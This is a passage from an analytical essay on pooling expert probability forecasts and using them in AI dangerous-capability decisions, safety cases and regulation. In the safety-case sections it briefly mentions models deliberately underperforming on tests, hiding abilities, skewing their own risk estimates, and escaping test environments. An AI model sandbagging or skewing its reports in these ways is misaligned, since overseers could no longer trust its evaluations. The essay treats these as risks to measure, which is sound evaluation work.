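When the experts are good, averaging their probabilities has the opposite fault and produces a forecast that is too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies a related result to forecasts of when something will happen.

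Suppose models pass a certain kind of test half the time. Two calibrated experts look at independent evidence about a new model, and each gives it either an 80% or a 20% chance of passing. When both say 80%, each has found evidence that favours a pass by 4 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour a pass by 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. Over many such tests, models would pass 94% of the time when the average forecast was 80%.

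Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that this underconfidence depends on how much the forecasters disagree. Quantile averaging can do better, but Krüger proves that it doesn't generally preserve calibration either. The paper also gives a reason to favor probability averaging despite its underconfidence. Under the squared penalty, the averaged forecast's penalty is always lower than the experts' average penalty, by an amount equal to the variance of their forecasts. For the six-month question, the average penalty for A, B and C is 0.025 if no model passes, and the penalty for their averaged forecast is 0.012. If a model does pass, the penalties are 0.808 and 0.795. The difference is about 0.014 in both cases when calculated from the unrounded penalties, though C alone would have a lower penalty than the averaged forecast if a model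 passed.

The proof about underconfidence applies to calibrated experts, who were a minority in the 49 studies. If each expert's range is too narrow, the extra width from disagreement is a useful correction. The narrow ranges and the extra width probably offset each other in Cooke's data, which would explain why probability averaging failed in only two studies.

Where averages really are too cautious, an analyst can push them away from 50%. This is called *extremizing*, and a common formula is:

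p* = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

An exponent a of 1 leaves the average unchanged. An exponent of 2 turns the example's average of 80% into 94%, which is the correct answer. If both experts had read the same evidence, however, 80% would already be correct, and extremizing would make the forecast too high. Forecasts that experts give after a group discussion are closer to this case of shared evidence, because the experts have already told each other what they know.

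Han and Budescu tested extremizing on the same students, who had also given the probability that each stock would end above $20. The group's median had a Brier penalty of 0.128, lower than 90% of the individual students' penalties could match or beat. The researchers then tried two exponents:

| Method | Exponent | Brier penalty of the group median |
|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 1 | 0.128 |
| Median of the exponents that suited each student best | 1.21 | 0.122 |
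| Exponent that suited the group median best | 2.17 | 0.116 |

With the larger exponent, the group did at least as well as each of its members. But Han and Budescu chose both exponents using the outcomes of the same 40 stocks they used to score the results, so the improvement is partly hindsight. A fair test would choose the exponent using one group of stocks and score it on another.

Han and Budescu also give a theoretical reason to extremize, which they take from the psychologist Jon Baron and co-workers. Errors near 0% and 100% can only go one way, so noise tends to pull forecasts towards the middle. People also confuse their own confidence with the confidence a well-informed forecaster would have, and someone who knows they are missing information stays closer to 50% than the group should.

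Extremizing can be hazardous for dangerous capabilities, though, because it pushes every probability below 50% towards zero. The exponent of 1.21 lowers the 11% chance of a pass within six months to about 7%, and the exponent of 2.17 lowers it to about 1%. The students' stock forecasts don't show which exponent, if either, suits a question about AI.

For rare events, extremizing can even move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone agrees that an event normally has a 5% chance, and two experts with separate evidence each raise this to 10%. Each expert's evidence roughly doubles the odds, so the combined forecast should be about 19%. The extremizing formula with an exponent of 2 instead gives 1.2%, because it uses 50% as the neutral starting point and so treats 10% as evidence against the event. That starting point is reasonable for whether a stock will end above a given price,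 but not for whether an epidemic will happen.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is more flexible. They average the probabilities, then adjust the result with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. A panel that forecasts benchmark scores every month could collect enough outcomes to fit such a curve, but nobody could do so for AI catastrophes. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews several alternatives, including dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging. In a panel of three, though, this leaves only the median forecast.

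### Averaging best guesses

Some organisers skip probabilities, ask each expert for a best guess and average the answers. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 570 calibration questions from the 49 studies, treating each expert's median as a best guess. They compared the error of the averaged medians with the error of the median of the experts' combined distribution.

The averaged medians typically had errors 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of the performance-weighted one. Combining the distributions first therefore made errors about 32% smaller (1 − 1/1.46) with equal weights and 39% smaller with performance weights. The paper reports improvements of 46% and 65%, but those figures measure how much larger the averaged medians' errors were.

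Averaging experts' medians can go wrong when a few of them are very high. On the question about Salmonella in ground beef, the answer was 200, but the experts' medians averaged 533. The medians of both combined distributions were quite close to 200. Across the 569 questions where the true value wasn't zero, averaging the medians gave answers that were off by at least five times the true value on 71 questions, compared with 35 for equally weighted distributions.

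Extreme guesses have an even larger effect on the average error. For the averaged medians, the mean error was 1,472 times the true value, but the typical error, measured by the geometric mean, was 0.63 times. For equally weighted distributions, the mean error was 3.8 times the true value and the typical error was 0.43 times.

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) argues that errors like these have fat tails, meaning that enormous misses are common enough to upset any average. Averaging more people's guesses normally brings the result closer to a stable value, but with fat-tailed errors this may never happen. For the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the average of a thousand draws varies exactly as much as a single draw. With even fatter tails, averaging more guesses makes the result worse, because a larger group is more likely to include someone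 who is wildly wrong.

Cooke reports that in real expert forecasts from several fields, adding experts or making the panel more diverse made averaged point forecasts worse. When experts gave probability distributions, larger and more diverse panels were more statistically accurate. Cooke concludes that nobody should combine point estimates from several experts by any method.

That advice may be too strict. The mathematical argument is about means, and extreme answers affect medians much less. The median of a thousand Cauchy draws is very close to the centre of the distribution. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a few enormous answers badly distorted the mean forecast for the full automation of labor but not the median. An organiser who has only best guesses can reasonably report their median. But no formula can recover the chance of an early pass from best guesses, because they contain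 no information about it.

### What a panel median hides

LEAP's headline figures are mostly medians, but its pooled distributions average the experts' probabilities, with weights that make the panel more representative. These distributions are meant to show the full spread of opinion. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't necessarily the most accurate forecasts, and cite Ranjan and Gneiting's proof as a reason.

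The researchers then use the variance formula for probability averaging to divide the spread into two parts. The average of the experts' variances measures how unsure each expert is, and the variance of their means measures how much they disagree. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the spread and disagreement 51%. For A, B and C, the shares were about 58% and 42%, measured on the logarithmic scale using lognormal curves through the 5th and 50th percentiles.

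One LEAP question asked what percentage of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%. The report gives three ranges around this figure, which look alike but have different meanings:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' median forecasts |
| 9% to 28% | The median of the experts' 25th percentiles, and the median of their 75th |
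| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the pooled distribution |

The first range shows only how much the experts disagree, and someone could mistake it for the panel's uncertainty about the outcome. The second shows how unsure a typical expert is, as if all the experts gave the same central estimate. The third is the widest because it includes both, but half of the pooled probability still lies outside it. The spread grows with time, from a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030.

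Experts can disagree widely even when their median forecast is unremarkable. The median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. If a planner prepares for 25%, about half the panel thinks that figure is far from the most likely one.

The same thing can happen with a question about danger. If B and C agreed with A, the panel's median chance of a pass within six months would be 5%. The actual median is also 5%, even though C's forecast is 27%. The average does differ, since it would be 5% if all three agreed but is 11% with their actual forecasts.

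Knowing which kind of spread is larger can help an organiser decide what to do next. When experts disagree but each is fairly sure, the organiser may benefit from finding out what evidence would change their minds, and perhaps from paying for an experiment. Persuading them to agree would narrow the pooled distribution, but it would not improve the forecast unless they had learned something. When experts agree that the outcome is very uncertain, asking more of them will accomplish little.

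Panel averages can also hide how much individual panelists change their forecasts. LEAP asked its panelists in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large an impact AI will have by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Yet of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

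## Matching the format to a safety case or policy decision

Depending on the formula used to combine them, the forecasts from experts A, B and C give a 3% to 11% chance that a model will pass the dangerous-capability test within six months. The difference matters only if it would change what someone does. A developer, a safety-case author and a regulator each need different information from the same experts, and they can work out what they need before anyone writes the questionnaire.

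### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for deciding when a probability is high enough to act on. Suppose that protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and that it avoids a loss of L if the event does happen. Someone who buys protection pays C. Someone who doesn't expects to lose p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore worth buying when:

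p > C / L

Suppose a developer can start building safeguards now at a cost of 1, and would lose 15 if a model passed within six months and the safeguards weren't ready. The trigger is then 1/15, or 6.7%. The unit doesn't matter, because the rule uses only the ratio.

| Formula | Chance of a pass within six months | Expected loss without safeguards | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 11% | 1.6 | Yes |
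| Median | 5% | 0.8 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | 0.6 | No |
| Quantile averaging | 3% | 0.5 | No |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the decisions differ only because of the pooling formula. Starting now would be justified under none of the formulas if the loss were less than about 9 times the cost, and under all of them if it were more than about 33 times the cost. Between those limits, the developer has to justify its choice of formula. Averaging the probabilities is the most defensible choice here, because the rule needs an expected loss. But weighting the experts by performance would lower that average to about 4% and reverse the decision. A developer that sees the answers before choosing the formula and weights can therefore choose the decision.

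The loss is also a forecast. A loss of 15 might represent a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. Someone who puts that chance at 0.3% would calculate a loss of 3 and a trigger of 33%, so starting would not be justified under any formula. The developer therefore needs a conditional forecast of harm as well as a forecast of the pass, and a fivefold disagreement about harm matters more than the choice of formula. L should include only the loss that the safeguards would avoid. If they would avoid half of a loss of 15, the trigger doubles from 6.7% to 13.3%.

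The rule assumes a single decision, but a developer could wait a month to see how the next model performs. Waiting is sensible if the developer would get good evidence in that time and the safeguards could still be ready when needed. The rule also doesn't apply if a government refuses to trade mass deaths against money.

### An early date for the developer

The cost-loss rule also determines which quantile a developer should ask for. If the trigger is 6.7%, the developer should ask for the date by which the chance of a pass reaches 6.7%. The latest sensible date to start building the safeguards is that date minus the time they take to build.

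| | Chance of a pass reaches 6.7% | Latest start if safeguards take six months |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Month 6.6 | In two or three weeks |
| Expert B | Month 13.2 | In about seven months |
| Expert C | Month 3.3 | Nearly three months ago |
| Probability averaging | Month 4.8 | About five weeks ago |

Few people can intuitively estimate a 6.7th percentile. An interviewer can instead ask for the chance of a pass within six months and compare the answer with the trigger, which leads to the same decision about whether to start today. The percentile is more useful when the building time might change, because the developer can subtract the new building time from it without asking the experts again.

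The 25th percentile, usually the earliest the LEAP panel gives, would be right only if the loss were four times the cost. Most people who worry about dangerous capabilities think the ratio is far higher.

The time needed to build safeguards is also uncertain, and developers need to know more than its average. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to take three months or nine. Expert A gives a 0.4% chance that a model passes within three months and a 15% chance within nine, so the chance that one passes before the safeguards are ready is about 7.7%. If the safeguards were certain to take six months, the same average, the chance would be 5%. Only the 7.7% chance exceeds the trigger, so developers should ask their engineers for quantiles of the building time as well.

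The forecast must be about the event that triggers the safeguard requirement. OpenAI requires safeguards against Critical capabilities while a model is still in development, so it needs to know when a model in training will first have the capability. That could be months before an outside evaluator publishes a result. Since panels have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, a developer should also check how often past milestones arrived before the panel's early quantile. If a fifth of them arrived before the 5th percentile, the developer should start work on safeguards much sooner than the table suggests.

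### An upper bound for a safety case

The author of a safety case often wants to show that a model can't do something. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue this for cyberattacks:

1. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on those that demand the least skill. One is that the model helps someone without technical training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security worker could.
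3. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as puzzles in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system, and sets a pass mark.
4. Testers show that the model stays below the mark even when they try hard to bring out its abilities.

If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, the harder ones are presumably out of reach too.

The claims in this template are either true or false, with no probabilities attached. Goemans and colleagues used a qualitative limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and they suggested adding probabilities to the claims in later work. That was honest, but the person who signs off the release still lacks the most important figure, an upper bound on the chance that the model has the ability after all.

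Some of that bound comes from ordinary statistics. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten failures put the limit at 26%. To bring it below 1%, testers need 299 failures in a row. The median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But even a 1% success rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

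The rest of the bound has to come from judgement, because the tests may miss the ability. Goemans and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The tasks may not resemble real attacks, the testers may not try hard enough, or the model may underperform on purpose. A hostile government may also have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on.

Suppose an expert thought before the tests that there was a 30% chance that the model had the ability, and thinks the tests would miss it 20% of the time. If a model without the ability always fails, the chance that this one has it after failing is:

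(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 7.9%

To get below 1%, the expert would have to believe that the tests miss the ability less than about 2.4% of the time. Debate should therefore focus on the miss rate, and evaluators can gather evidence on it. For example, one team could train a model to hide a known ability, and another could try to bring it out.

This decision suits a fixed-value question such as "This model failed these tests under these conditions. What is the chance that an untrained attacker could use it to find a serious flaw in a power company's network?" An answer such as "unlikely" would be too vague. The organisers would do better to compare the panel's average with the limit than to use its highest answer as the upper bound, because the highest answer tends to rise as more experts join. They should also require the developer to respond to the expert who gave the highest answer.

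This kind of argument stops working once a model has the ability, as OpenAI's Astra does. The safety case then has to depend on the safeguards, and experts have to estimate how often those fail under attack.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Tests can only show what the latest checkpoint does, so a case for continuing has to include a forecast of what the next one will do. A good question would be "What is the chance that the model passes this test by the next checkpoint?" The outcome would be known within weeks, so the developer could learn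 whose forecasts to trust.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for three stages: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The useful forecast also depends on the stage. Before staff use the model, the developer needs to estimate the probability that the model has a dangerous ability or could escape its test environment. Before release, it needs to estimate the probability that outsiders will get past the safeguards, which depends on how many people will try.

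### The same question for every company

Regulators have to compare companies, but the companies' own forecasts are hard to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution. It can draw on surveys and combined forecasts made with other companies, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

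That duty is sensible, but it allows answers that can't be compared. Suppose two companies both hold expert A's belief. One reports a range of 12 to 27 months, using the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the other reports 6 to 48 months, using the 5th and 95th. Both have complied, but the second looks far more worried about an early pass. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to state the percentiles for every range.

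Companies also define their own tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but no settled tiers for harmful manipulation. The summary gives no date by which OpenAI expects to reach any tier. The code's duty to estimate these dates applies to the full framework, so OpenAI may have made estimates that outsiders can't score.

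OpenAI may have no cyber-offence tier left to forecast. Its top tier has almost the same wording as its Critical threshold, which the company says Astra meets. If Astra has reached the top tier, a regulator that wants warning of the next big increase in cyber capability would first have to get OpenAI to define a higher one.

Some of the remaining tiers would make better forecasting questions than others. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year helps because the baseline would otherwise shift as ordinary tools improved. "Meaningful" still needs a number, such as a doubling of novices' success rate in a laboratory trial. The top tier for loss of control covers a model better than the most expert people at "most complex projects", and honest judges could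 easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

Words for harm vary just as much. California's law on frontier AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). In the Delphi study of 272 experts, "catastrophic" harm started at a million deaths or $100 billion, so a 5% chance of catastrophe would mean something very different under each definition.

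Under its framework, OpenAI treats one-off test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is a very low trigger for action. If "cannot rule out" means a chance above 1%, the cost-loss rule supports this policy when the avoidable loss is more than 100 times the cost of acting, which is plausible for a Critical model.

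OpenAI doesn't publish the probability that Astra is Critical. On August 7, 2026, it said it couldn't rule this out, and eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI later said it had earlier thought that Astra "might" reach this level. A regulator couldn't have told from these words whether the company had become more worried between the first two statements.

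Fixed-value questions work best for comparing companies. Every company could give the chance that it will have a model that passes the same public test by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, and the chance that it never will. A common panel could answer the same questions about each company, which the code seems to permit because it allows shared surveys. Companies know about their unreleased models and the panel doesn't, so the two sets of forecasts should differ. But if a company's dates are consistently later than the panel's, the regulator should ask why.

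A regulator can require the same four probabilities from everyone and still let each company make its own safety argument. Safety engineers may object to so much standardisation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules, because a safety case should fit a particular system in a particular setting and change along with it. This is a fair warning about arguments, but it doesn't apply to forecasts.

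### Can a safety case rest on experts' numbers?

Safety cases and forecasts have different purposes. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't designed to estimate how likely or how severe a harm is, and therefore want risk models to produce those estimates and safety cases to include them as evidence. The objections below are about how far a safety case can rely on that evidence.

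Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 specialists, who thought that good estimates require knowledge of both the relevant field, such as virology or network security, and how AI is changing it. Very few people have both. Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to become more common, and some participants thought that good generalist forecasters could fill part of the gap. For now, the same few people may advise developers, auditors and regulators, so three reassuring reports might all rest on one person's opinion. A safety case should therefore state how many people gave each estimate and whether they worked on the model.

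Language models could serve as extra respondents, but Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity. A model that helps estimate the risk from similar systems may share those systems' blind spots, and a sufficiently capable one might deliberately skew its answers. At the very least, a developer shouldn't ask a model to estimate the chance that it is hiding its own abilities.

Novel hazards are harder still. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so their template relies on monitoring for new attacks after release and taking the model offline if necessary. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) object in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that if anyone doubts it will work, the developer has to assess the risk from attacks the monitoring would miss, which nobody can describe.

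Nobody can say much about the probability of an unspecified attack, but people who respond to security incidents can estimate how many days it would take to notice a new kind of attack, and past cases offer some check on their answers. The 90th or 95th percentile of that time is the useful estimate, because the attacks that take longest to notice cause the most damage. These estimates don't help with models whose weights are public, because the developer can't take those models offline. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand an attack that nobody had foreseen.

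Even a thorough list of hazards is incomplete. The specialists at the workshop thought many current risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. If a model covers five scenarios that each have a 0.1% chance and together make up half of the real risk, it gives about 0.5% when the real risk is about 1%. Such an estimate may be good enough to decide which safeguard to improve first. But a safety case needs an upper bound, so its author has to add an allowance for missing scenarios and explain where that allowance came from.

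The people giving the estimates may also have an interest in the answer. A developer's staff want to release the model, and Barrett and colleagues expect them to choose tests and interpret evidence in ways that favour release, perhaps without noticing. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues propose a process modelled on a trial, in which the developer makes the best case it can and challengers inside and outside the company look for flaws. As an example, they cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

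Opposing biases cancel out only if the two sides are about equally strong, but a developer has the model, the data and most of the staff. Challengers need enough access to run their own tests, and they should write down their probabilities before they see the developer's so that they don't use its figure as their starting point. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both help a developer with its risk model and audit it.

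The most technical objection is that confidence drains away as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined one small part of the template, the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on seven things, which are three main claims (detection within one day, a revised safety case within five, and shutdown within one) and four supporting assumptions. If all seven have to hold and are independent, the overall confidence is their product. For 95% confidence in the whole, each part needs:

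0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

An argument with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. With seven parts at a more realistic 95% each, the overall confidence is only 70%.

The true figure depends on how the doubts are related. Seven doubts of 5% leave 65% confidence in the worst case, where no two come true together, and 95% in the best case, where they all come true together or not at all. The real claims share a budget and a team, as Barrett and colleagues note, so the figure is probably somewhere in between. That range is very wide for a decision about release, and asking experts about each claim separately won't narrow it. Experts also need to be asked a conditional question, such as "If detection took longer than a day, how likely is it that the shutdown would be late too?"

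Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, because every extra claim an author adds lowers the total. A claim can also be false without anyone getting hurt. If detection takes two days instead of one, the argument fails, but there may have been no attack to detect. So 70% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 30% chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues treat the low totals as a warning about the method as well as about AI, and point out that independent lines of argument can raise confidence. Two independent reasons for believing a claim, each 90% reliable, leave a doubt of 1%.

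Another option is to put the probability inside the claim, as in "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year is at most 0.1%". This is much closer to what a regulator needs, but doubt about the argument still affects the overall risk. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in an argument for 0.1%, and think the risk would be 2% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Experts therefore have to judge both the risk and whether the argument is sound, and a safety case that reports only their answer about the risk will look too reassuring.

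People's probability estimates are also least reliable at extreme confidence levels like 99.3%. Interviewers would probably do better to ask for the chance that the claim is false, which is about 1 in 140 here, and to include some questions about rare failures with known rates.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. More precise numbers wouldn't answer this objection. Aircraft engineers base the safety case for a plane on decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as only one part of the evidence. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a forecast added just before release comes too late to do much good. If the developer asked the same question at the start of development, the answer could still change how the developer trains the model, and the developer could ask it again at each stage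 to see whether the answer changes.

Forecasts can still help developers despite these problems. Anyone who releases a model has already judged that the risk is low enough, and a written probability at least lets other people challenge that judgement. But the problems are a reason not to let a safety case depend on one number from one panel. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm requirements that apply whatever the estimates are. AI developers could do the same for the worst harms, for example by never testing a model's hacking skills on a computer with internet access, however small the experts think the risk is.

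The table matches each decision to a format.

| Decision | Suitable format | Main failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model lack a dangerous ability? | Chance that it has the ability despite failing the tests | The tests miss the ability | Measure the miss rate on models with known hidden abilities |
| Should training continue? | Chance of a pass by the next checkpoint | Progress is faster than expected | Score the forecasts at every checkpoint |
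| When should work on safeguards start? | Early quantile, at the level given by cost divided by loss | The early date is too late | Count how often past milestones arrived before the early quantile |
| Which companies are closest to a threshold? | Chance of passing one public test by fixed dates, with "never" separate | Companies use different definitions or play down the risk | Ask an independent panel the same questions |
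| Is a safeguard against rare harm worth its cost? | Conditional probabilities for each step, plus a direct overall estimate | The answer depends on the format or the pooling formula | Split the panel between formats, and see whether another formula reverses the decision |
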